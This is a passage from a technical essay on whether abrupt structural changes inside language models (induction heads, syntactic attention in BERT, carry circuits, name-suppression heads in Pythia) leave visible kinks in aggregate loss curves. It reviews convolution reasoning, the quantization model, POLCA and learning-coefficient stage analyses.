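$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

This operation, called a convolution, places a copy of the pulse at every learning time and adds the copies together. If p changes little over the width of a pulse, the integral is close to p(t) times the average drop. The sharpness r then has almost no effect, so the aggregate curve looks nearly the same whether each token takes 50 steps to improve or 500.

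The invented run from the first section, with L = 2 + 20/√t, improves by 0.00001 nats per step at step 10,000. If each token's loss drops by 1 nat at its learning time, about 0.9% of tokens drop in the next 1,000 steps. The loss on each of those tokens falls abruptly, but the average loss falls smoothly by 0.009 nats. For a power law with exponent a, the density of learning times τ must fall as τ^−(a+1).

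### A synchronised change on a real curve

A group of tokens that all improve at once can stand out from this background. Whether it does depends on how fast everything else is improving. For the one-break curve that Mircea and colleagues fitted to their 37-million-parameter model, the background rate is

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{L}{t}\left[s + \Delta\,\frac{u}{1+u}\right], \qquad u = (t/t_d)^{1/f}$$

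At step 5,000, the loss is 3.78 nats and the bracket is 0.135, so the background lowers the loss by 0.0001 nats per step. At step 50,000, the loss is 3.48 nats and the bracket is 0.016, so the rate is 0.0000011 nats per step. The background therefore takes about 100 steps to lower the loss by 0.01 nats at step 5,000, and about 9,000 steps at step 50,000.

Now suppose that the last section's example, a drop of 1 nat on 1% of tokens, happens on this curve, with the same learning time for every affected token. With 1/r = 100, it adds at most 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025 nats per step. The table also shows a change ten times wider:

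| Learning time (step) | 1/r (steps) | Peak added rate, relative to background | Noise-free curve still convex? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 100 | 24% | No |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 2.4% | Yes |
| 50,000 | 100 | 22 times | No |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 times | No |

The last column uses one of Olsson and colleagues' descriptions of the induction bump, a place where the loss curve stops being convex. This happens when the pulse rises faster than the background rate falls. If q is the share of tokens affected, the pulse rises fastest about 1.3/r steps before its centre, where the added rate grows each step by

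$$\frac{q\,D\,r^2}{6\sqrt{3}}$$

For the narrow change, this is 9.6 × 10⁻⁸ nats per step squared, about twice the rate at which the background loss's decline is slowing at step 5,000. The value scales with r², so it is only a hundredth as large for the wider change. At step 5,000, the curve stays convex unless the change's width, 1/r, is below about 140 steps.

A convex loss curve can still contain a change. The wide change at step 5,000 eventually lowers the loss by the same 0.01 nats, but detecting it requires an accurate baseline, and this model's slope is already changing at that step for other reasons. Late in training, the background is so flat that even a slow change is noticeable, although batch noise may still hide it.

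### Share, size and synchrony

A change is visible in the averaged loss curve only if it affects a large enough share of tokens, lowers their loss by enough, and does so at nearly the same time for all of them.

The change in aggregate loss equals the share of tokens affected times the average change in loss on those tokens, so a drop of 1 nat on 1% of tokens has the same effect as a drop of 0.1 nats on 10%. An ability that helps with few tokens can therefore lower the aggregate loss only slightly. If a circuit helps with one token in 10,000, and takes the model from a uniform guess over 50,257 tokens to complete certainty in the correct one, the aggregate loss falls by only about 0.001 nats. It falls even less if the loss on other tokens rises at the same time.

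Differences in when tokens are learned can hide a change even if the product is large. A pulse with 1/r = 100 has a standard deviation of about 180 steps. If the learning times of the 1% of tokens have a standard deviation of 1,000 steps, the combined pulse has a standard deviation of about 1,016. Its peak is less than a sixth as high as before, and the curve stays convex at step 5,000. Making every token's drop twice as sharp would raise that peak by only about 1%. So a circuit could form within a few dozen steps and still produce a slow, shallow change in the loss if the rest of the network learns to use it much earlier in some contexts than in others.

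Induction heads do well on all three conditions, because repeated pairs of tokens are common enough for many predictions to improve together.

### The quantization model

An earlier theory had already explained smooth loss curves as sums of sudden improvements. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, in order of how often they are useful. Suppose skill k is needed for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount. After the network has learned n skills, the loss still to be gained is proportional to n^−α. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, then n grows as t^(1/(α+1)), and

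$$L(t) - E \propto t^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

This power law is made entirely of jumps, which become hard to see because each removes a smaller fraction of the remaining reducible loss. Skill k removes about α/k of it, so with α = 0.4 the tenth skill removes 4% and the thousandth 0.04%. Late jumps are therefore tiny even if the network finishes each skill before starting the next. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) derives the same power law, also assuming that skills are learned one at a time. If several skills develop at once, their overlap smooths the curve further.

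Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on a task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly. The average fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. One reason is that learning of rare subtasks was delayed less than the theory assumes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory usually underestimates this exponent.

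For language models, the theory instead overestimates the exponent over training steps. In the Pythia family, loss falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. If that exponent is α, the theory predicts 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06.

The idea that each prediction improves in a single jump fits language less well. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" compares Pythia models of different sizes and finds that the loss on some tokens drops at one particular size, but on most tokens it improves at several. It calls the second kind polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. Some of the sharp drops could be noise, because there was only one run of each size. The paper acknowledges that treating improvement with scale as smooth may be simpler than assuming that most tokens depend on many hidden jumps.

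*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves a related result for a network with one hidden layer. The network learns the components of its target at times that follow a power law, and its total loss also follows a power law. Averaging can therefore hide abrupt changes in such a network, but we need measurements of individual tokens to know whether the same thing happens in language models.

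### Learning times in real training runs

Wang and colleagues made those measurements on a much larger scale. They fitted a sigmoid to the loss on each token in a fixed validation set, allowing for tokens that got worse as well as better. They then aligned the pulses by learning time, averaged them to obtain g, and convolved g with the measured distribution of learning times. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the result closely matched the rate at which the validation loss fell. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with progressively fewer later in training.

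The study covers more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens, though no single run combined the two maximums. Most of the runs were used to compare loss across separate runs rather than over the course of one run. Fifty varied the amount of training data for one 290-million-parameter model, and sixty varied model size with the data fixed at 10 billion tokens. In those experiments, a token's "learning time" is the amount of data or the model size at which its loss drops. For the loss curve of a single run, the main evidence from real text comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with support from four 19-million-parameter models. With different data mixtures and tokenizers, the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in the rate of improvement.

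An experiment on synthetic arithmetic shows more directly that the distribution of learning times shapes the curve. A small transformer learned to evaluate expressions of ten different lengths, modulo 23. It learned short expressions first and long ones last, and the loss on each answer dropped within a limited interval. When every length was equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. Abrupt drops on individual tokens can therefore produce quite different aggregate curves.

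Learning times were also useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues used a 290-million-parameter reference model to estimate them for a billion candidate tokens. They then ranked text samples by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and trained from step 2,000 on with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. In the arithmetic task, similar reweighting moved learning times earlier but left the pulses about the same height.

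### What the fits can and can't show

The match between the reconstructed and measured curves is limited evidence for abrupt learning, because almost any reasonably narrow pulse would give the same match. The learning times are spread so widely that the aggregate rate depends mainly on how many tokens have their learning time at each step and on the average size of their drops. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) makes the general point that step-like learning events can add up to any curve that only goes down.

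The similarity between pulses is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues compared average pulses from seven kinds of text, including code and mathematics, and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 between each and the overall average. But if the pulses are derivatives of the fitted sigmoids, as the paper's formula suggests, they all have the same shape by construction and differ only in height and width.

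A better test is how well the sigmoid fits each token's loss. The appendices don't report how good the individual fits are on real text or what share of them are poor. They do show 50 examples from across training, but Wang and colleagues chose these for their strong signal. The average of all the fitted curves matches the average loss, but errors on individual tokens can cancel out in the average. For some examples, the same token's loss drops at about the same time in three independent runs. This is stronger evidence that those drops are real, since chance fluctuations would not line up across runs.

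Fitting a single sigmoid to each token's loss also assumes that each token has one main change. Suppose a token's loss falls by 0.6 nats at step 10,000 and by 0.4 at step 60,000. With only one learning time, the fit either misses one drop or shows a slow decline across both. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that a single example can depend on several breakthroughs at different times, so a breakthrough can be hidden even without averaging over tokens.

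The disagreement is partly about how the patterns needed to predict a token combine. Wang and colleagues explain the spread of learning times by proposing that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned every pattern it requires. Its loss then drops once, and learning the earlier patterns may not change it. If each pattern instead helps a little by itself, the loss falls in several stages, as it did for most tokens across the Pythia models. The loss trajectories of a million tokens are public, so someone could fit curves with one drop, two drops and a steady decline to each token, then compare their predictions at checkpoints left out of the fit.

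The steady decline belongs in that comparison because a power law doesn't require any abrupt learning. Suppose the reducible loss on each token decays exponentially, as e^(−λt), and the rates λ follow a gamma distribution with shape a and scale θ. The average is then

$$(1+\theta t)^{-a}$$

which approaches a power law even though every token improves gradually. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) includes this result and finds that several distinct mechanisms produce power-law curves of indistinguishable shape. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) gives another explanation, in which the softmax function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities makes the loss fall roughly as t^(−1/3), whether or not the data contain a power law. The plateaus in the published token trajectories count against purely exponential decay for those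 tokens, but the aggregate curve alone can't rule it out.

The faster training doesn't establish whether losses drop abruptly either. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth power law to the loss on each text sample and favoured the samples with the largest predicted improvement. This sped up training by about 12%, so the practical gain doesn't seem to depend on fitting abrupt drops. But a sample contains many tokens, so its loss could be smooth even if the loss on each token is not.

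Even a genuine drop in loss on one token can occur without a new circuit forming. The model may have memorised a phrase, or an existing circuit may have become strong enough to change the prediction. The relevant structure can also develop before the drop. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually build internal features before suddenly mastering the task. If a model learns many tokens at the same point in training, researchers could test for a common circuit by removing components, as Olsson and colleagues did with attention heads.

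## How often does real structural change leave a visible kink?

A visibility rate would be the share of structural changes that a detector can find in the aggregate loss curve. To measure it, researchers would need a dated list of structural changes compiled without looking at the loss. If they started from bumps in the loss and then looked for causes, every change on the list would be visible. They would also have to choose the detector in advance and fix its false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every step finds every change.

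Some alarms will match a change by luck. If an accidental alarm falls in a matching window with probability c, and a share m of the changes have an alarm in their window, the corrected rate is

$$V = \frac{m-c}{1-c}$$

If a detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 steps on average, and an alarm within 500 steps on either side of a change counts as a match, then the probability of a match by chance, c, is about 0.095. If 8 of 20 changes have a matching alarm, the match rate m is 0.40, and V, the estimated fraction of changes that leave a visible kink, is 0.34. Twenty changes are too few for a useful estimate, since the 95% interval for m runs from 0.19 to 0.64. Narrowing it to about 0.10 either way would take roughly 100 independent changes.

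The rate also depends on the minimum size of change that is counted. Including many minor circuits would lower the rate, even though the loss curves would be the same.

None of the studies below has the list, the detector and the false-alarm rate together. They are individual cases, which can help explain why some changes are visible and others aren't.

### Grammar in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer BERT three times with different random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, well after the learning-rate warm-up ended at step 10,000.

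Earlier work had found that some of BERT's attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as linking verbs to their objects or nouns to their adjectives. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they treated each word's strongest attention link in a head as a prediction of the word it modifies. They then picked the best head for each type of relation and counted the correct predictions on 1,000 newspaper articles.

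This score rose abruptly as the loss began its steep fall, then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and the model then became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A single drop in the loss therefore covers two changes, one in the attention heads and one in the model's abilities. Anyone calculating a visibility rate would have to decide whether one alarm counts as detecting both.

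To test whether the attention structure mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight that any head places between the two. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The loss covers only the hidden words and excludes the added term.

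| Syntactic attention | Loss (nats) | Accuracy on grammar pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With suppression throughout, neither the attention score nor the grammar accuracy jumped clearly. The loss had its break at about step 6,000 instead and then declined more gradually. The drop between steps 20,000 and 30,000 therefore seems to depend on something the penalty removes.

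Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may act on a property closely related to syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed model put less attention on nearby words in general. They suggest that it relied more on distant context, which would also leave it with less to gain later.

The loss level is a poor indicator of how much of this structure a model has. Rewarding the structure lowered the loss early in training but raised it later. Across 25 public BERT runs with different seeds, the attention score had no significant correlation with the loss or with grammar accuracy.

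Even this large change can be hard to date from saved checkpoints. Five of those 25 public runs have intermediate checkpoints, and in all five the attention score had already risen and levelled off within 20,000 steps. The checkpoints are too far apart to show when the rise happened or whether the loss had a break at the same time.

The same study also includes a case where abrupt changes left no visible kink. Chen and colleagues measured how well each model predicted a hidden word from short passages of different lengths. In the suppressed model, performance improved abruptly for the longer passages first and for the shorter ones later, while the validation loss fell smoothly after its early break. In the normal model, performance seemed to improve at all lengths together, during the steep drop in loss. We would expect this pattern if the visibility of abrupt improvements in the average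 loss depends on whether they happen at the same time. However, the normal model's improvements came later in training, when checkpoints were further apart, so they may only look simultaneous.

### A statistic that always finds a break

Chen and colleagues dated these changes with a simple statistic. For a series f and a fixed distance Δ, the break is the time t that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

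The formula subtracts the change over the previous Δ steps from the change over the next Δ steps. Suppose an attention score is 0.20, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.55 at steps 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000, and Δ is 5,000. The result is 0.30 at step 20,000 and −0.25 at step 25,000, so the break is at step 20,000, where the rise begins.

If the losses at those four steps are 4.0, 3.9, 3.0 and 2.8 nats, the formula gives −0.8 at step 20,000 and 0.7 at step 25,000. The formula as printed takes the maximum, which locates the end of the drop in loss. To find the beginning, an analyst has to use the minimum instead.

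The statistic also has no threshold, so it returns a date for any series. On the first section's invented run with no break, the maximum is at the earliest date the formula can use, because an ordinary loss curve bends most sharply at the start. The minimum is at the latest date. On a flat series of pure noise, the date it returns is almost random.

The statistic is also inefficient on a noisy training log because it uses only three readings. With Δ = 500, the invented run's kink adds 0.02 nats to the statistic. If each reading has noise of 0.03 nats, the statistic has a standard deviation of √6 × 0.03, or 0.073 nats, so the expected score is 0.27 standard errors. The regression in the section on thresholds used all 1,000 readings in the same window and had an expected score of 3.0. Chen and colleagues mostly applied the statistic to large jumps in evaluation scores that recurred in all three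 runs, where this weakness matters much less.

### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for breaks that don't show up in the average loss, using a method they call POLCA. It tracks each token's loss separately and divides the change in that loss among directions in the network's parameter space.

If the parameters move from θ_t to θ_{t+1} between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on token x is approximately

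$$\ell_x(\theta_{t+1})-\ell_x(\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla \ell_x(\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

Each b is a direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. The first factor is how fast the token's loss changes along b, and the second is how far the network moved along b. POLCA adds a correction for curvature. Summing one direction's contributions over time gives a curve for each token, and Kangaslahti and colleagues call this curve the projected loss.

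A token's projected loss can change sharply while its actual loss stays almost flat. For example, movement along one direction might lower the loss by 0.10 nats while movement along another raises it by 0.09, so the actual loss falls by only 0.01.

They used the directions in which the loss surface curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, and dropped any along which the average loss rose over training. For each remaining direction, they excluded tokens whose loss rose along it, then grouped the rest by the shape of their projected-loss curves.

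The main test used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each answer has four digits, so 1,250 test problems gave 5,000 output tokens. Clustering the tokens by their actual loss substantially separated the digit positions, because the model learned some positions earlier than others. It did not separate digits that need a carry from those that don't.

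Kangaslahti and colleagues measured this separation by carry homogeneity, the highest proportion of tokens needing a carry in any cluster. They also counted "hidden breakthroughs", which are clusters whose tokens have an average break date after step 1,000, where the mean loss levels off.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest carry homogeneity | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
| --- | --- | --- |
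| Actual loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss change from individual parameters | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 0.973 | 35.5% |

If the numbers being added have random digits, about 45% of tens digits and just under 50% of hundreds digits need a carry. A homogeneity of 0.514 is therefore hardly better than that of a random mixture. The cluster with a homogeneity of 0.973 is much better, and it contained 74% of the relevant carry tokens.

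The random-direction result suggests that the choice of directions matters less for finding carries. POLCA also has an advantage in this comparison because the table reports its best cluster from up to 50 sets, one per direction, while the actual loss gives only one set.

### Why 35.5% is not a visibility rate

The 35.5% in the last column is the share of clusters that are hidden, which may differ from the share of real changes that are hidden. The same change in the network could produce clusters in several directions, and a cluster may contain tokens that depend on different changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues show that the tokens in some clusters share an understandable skill, but they don't establish a separate circuit for each cluster by removing components.

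The other 64.5% are not visible changes either. Their average break date falls before step 1,000, when the loss is still dropping quickly, and a change then may leave no separate mark on the curve.

The method almost guarantees a result of zero for the actual loss. The cutoff is the step where the mean loss flattens, and the break statistic gives each curve only one date. A token with a large early drop and a small later one will normally get the early date, so the later change isn't counted.

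The break statistic is also a problem for the POLCA curves. Suppose a cluster had 150 tokens, the minimum size, and their curves were flat apart from independent noise. Their break dates would be spread over the 10,000 steps of training and average about 5,000, so the cluster would count as having a hidden breakthrough. Even a cluster in which 80% of tokens break at step 300 would qualify if the other 20% had random break dates, because the average would be about 1,240.

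Noise probably doesn't explain the whole result, since only 3.1% of clusters from random directions pass the same test. But training tends to oscillate in directions of high curvature, so random directions may have smoother curves. Repeating the analysis on curves with realistic noise and no late change would give the method's false-alarm rate.

Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on ordinary text from Wikipedia for 14,000 steps and followed 12,600 tokens at checkpoints 200 steps apart. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss dropped suddenly while its average actual loss stayed smooth. Clustering by actual loss found sudden drops only very early in training.

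For some pairs of clusters, the loss fell on one and rose on the other. Movement along one direction, for example, lowered the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them and raised it on similar phrases, such as items in a list. These changes would partly cancel in an average over both groups, as in the zero-sum learning that Mircea and colleagues describe.

These curves are good evidence that a smooth loss can contain offsetting contributions, but weaker evidence that the model's predictions changed abruptly, because the actual loss on those same tokens was also smooth.

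### A temporary mistake in Pythia

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a hidden case with better evidence about the network's components. It studies a task with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary, the name that appears once.

An untrained model should choose correctly between the two names about half the time. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 before recovering to nearly 100%. Meanwhile, the average loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip in accuracy also appeared in all nine additional runs with a different seed, data order or initialisation.

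Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to attention heads that copy the repeated name. They selected these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. They replaced each head's output at the end of the sentence with its average output on prompts without a repeated name. This made the model favour the correct name more, and the same test worked in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

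Another head later learns to lower the repeated name's score. At the low point in the 160-million-parameter model, this head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name. In each of the three models, Dahiya and Blondin copied the corresponding head's final parameters into the early checkpoint. This alone produced 35% to 68% of the gain in preference for the correct name that each model made by the end of training.

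Evidence other than the loss shows that the way the model chooses between the names did change, but the effect on the average loss is far too small to see. At the low point, the correct name had a mean probability of 0.0118, which corresponds to a mean loss of at least 4.4 nats. If one token in 10,000 is of this kind and the loss on those tokens falls by 4.4 nats, the aggregate loss falls by 0.00044 nats. Ordinary improvement lowered the loss by that much about every four steps over the nine thousand steps in question.

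The loss on the correct name might not have risen while accuracy was falling, because accuracy depends only on which name has the higher probability. Suppose the correct name's probability rose from 0.001 to 0.012 and the repeated name's rose from 0.001 to 0.024. The model would choose the wrong name more often, but its loss on the correct name would fall by about 2.5 nats. A loss curve for these tokens alone could therefore also fail to show the mistake.

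It is less clear how abrupt the change was. The released models have checkpoints only every 1,000 steps around the dip. A separately trained model has them every 50 steps and reaches its lowest accuracy at step 2,850, but the suppressing head's contribution grows throughout the recovery. Dahiya and Blondin show that the loss didn't rise with the errors, but a loss that falls at every checkpoint can still contain a kink, so their finding doesn't rule out a changepoint.

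### Stages found from the shape of the loss surface

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring how often structural change is visible in the loss curve. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, later retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they divided training into stages using a measure called the local learning coefficient, then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

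The coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters near a checkpoint. To estimate it, Hoogland and colleagues move the parameters in small random steps, pulling them back towards the checkpoint, and record how much the loss rises on average. If many movements leave the loss almost unchanged, the coefficient is low. They fit a smooth curve to the coefficient over training and place a stage boundary wherever the curve is level or nearly level. They use losses at altered parameters but don't look for bends in the loss curve.

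They applied the method to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and to a smaller transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. The last column of the table gives the fall in loss per doubling of the step count during each stage. For each model's first stage, the calculation starts at step 1.

| Stage | Last step | Main change found | Fall in loss | Fall per doubling of steps |
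| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language 1 | 900 | Learns which token tends to follow which | 2.33 | 0.24 |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | Learns common short phrases | 1.22 | 0.43 |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | Induction heads form | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Language 5 | 50,000 | None | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | Learns the best guess without context | 0.32 | 0.03 |
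| Regression 2 | 40,000 | Learns to use the examples | 2.21 | 0.42 |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | Many normalisation weights go to zero | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | The same collapse spreads | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Regression 5 | 500,000 | None | 0.029 | 0.05 |

The losses for the language model are in nats, and those for the regression model are squared errors.

Hoogland and colleagues report that the first two boundaries in the regression model are clearly visible in the loss, unlike the boundaries in the language model. The rates of improvement in the last column are consistent with this. In the regression model, the rate rises more than tenfold at the first boundary, falls about tenfold at the second, and hardly changes at the other two. In the language model, the rate stays between 0.40 and 0.47 from the second stage to the fourth, although the whole induction circuit forms in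 that period.

The language result seems to conflict with the induction bump that Olsson and colleagues saw in small models. Both findings could be right, because stage boundaries fall where the coefficient levels off, and a bump would probably fall inside the stage in which the heads form. Averaging over a whole stage could also hide a short bump. Running one detector on both sets of loss curves would settle whether they differ.

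The later regression stages are hidden for another reason. As the normalisation weights collapsed, the model continued to improve slightly on typical inputs but got worse on inputs much larger than usual. A test set drawn from the training distribution contains few of those, so the test loss doesn't reflect most of this substantial change in the network.

Two of the eight boundaries (25%) are clearly visible. With so few boundaries, the plausible range is 3% to 65% even when they are treated as independent, and they come from only two training setups. "Clearly visible" is also a judgement by eye, with no false-alarm rate. The two final stages have no known structural change, so the boundaries before them may not belong on the list.

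Hoogland and colleagues note that the stage boundaries vary with checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for calling a curve level, and whether the slope is taken against steps or their logarithm. In three of five language-model runs, the last stage split further. If those extra boundaries are also hard to see in the loss, they would lower the rate of visible kinks.

### What the cases have in common

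*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports another visible case, which helps explain why some changes are abrupt. The training loss on a synthetic task has two plateaus with a sudden drop between them. In a simplified version of the network, the drop depends on two numbers: how strongly the first layer acts as a previous-token head, and how strongly the second acts as an induction head. The loss is almost flat while both numbers are near zero, but falls steeply where both are around 1. The two layers depend on each other, so most of the reduction in loss comes at once.

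The table puts the cases together. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Change | Share of tokens affected | How abrupt | Checkpoint spacing | Visible in aggregate loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads in small models (Olsson and colleagues) | Large enough for a bump; varies with repetition in the text | About 2,000 steps | About 50 steps | Yes, by eye |
| Syntactic attention in BERT (Chen and colleagues) | Probably large | Loss drop lasts about 10,000 steps | Wider later in training | Yes |
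| Phrase prediction in BERT with that attention suppressed (Chen and colleagues) | — | Abrupt at each passage length, but at different times | Wider later in training | No, after the first break |
| Carrying in addition (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | Roughly a quarter, leaving out the thousands digit | Abrupt along some directions | 20 steps | No separate break |
| Grammar in the Wikipedia model (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | — | Abrupt along some directions | 200 steps | No |
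| Choosing between names in Pythia (Dahiya and Blondin) | Probably tiny | Recovery is gradual | 1,000 steps; 50 in one extra model | Loss falls throughout |
| Language-model stages (Hoogland and colleagues) | Differs by stage | 900 to 33,000 steps per stage | — | No clear boundaries |
| Regression stages (Hoogland and colleagues) | Nearly all in stage 2; mainly unusual inputs in stages 3 and 4 | 1,000 to 194,000 steps per stage | — | Two of four boundaries |
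| Two-layer matching on a synthetic task (*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*) | — | One sudden drop | — | Yes |

The visible changes seem to be those that improve many predictions at about the same time, which fits the convolution model in the previous section. But the carrying skill affects a large share of tokens and leaves no separate break, so a large share is not enough. The entries for share are mostly guesses, because these studies rarely count the affected tokens.

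The proportion of visible cases in this table is not a reliable estimate of how often structural changes are visible in the loss. Olsson and colleagues noticed the induction bump in a loss curve before they explained it, so that case might not have entered the literature if it had been invisible. Kangaslahti and colleagues, by contrast, set out to find hidden changes. Researchers also have little reason to write about a small circuit that forms without a surprising effect on the loss, although such circuits may be the most common kind.

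A public run with closely spaced checkpoints, such as OPEN-1B, would allow a fairer count. Researchers could date changes in many attention heads from the checkpoints alone, confirm them by removing the heads, and then run a detector with a preset false-alarm rate on the held-out loss. Finding and confirming the changes would take more work than running the detector, because a precise rate needs about 100 confirmed changes and most of the studies here examine only a few.
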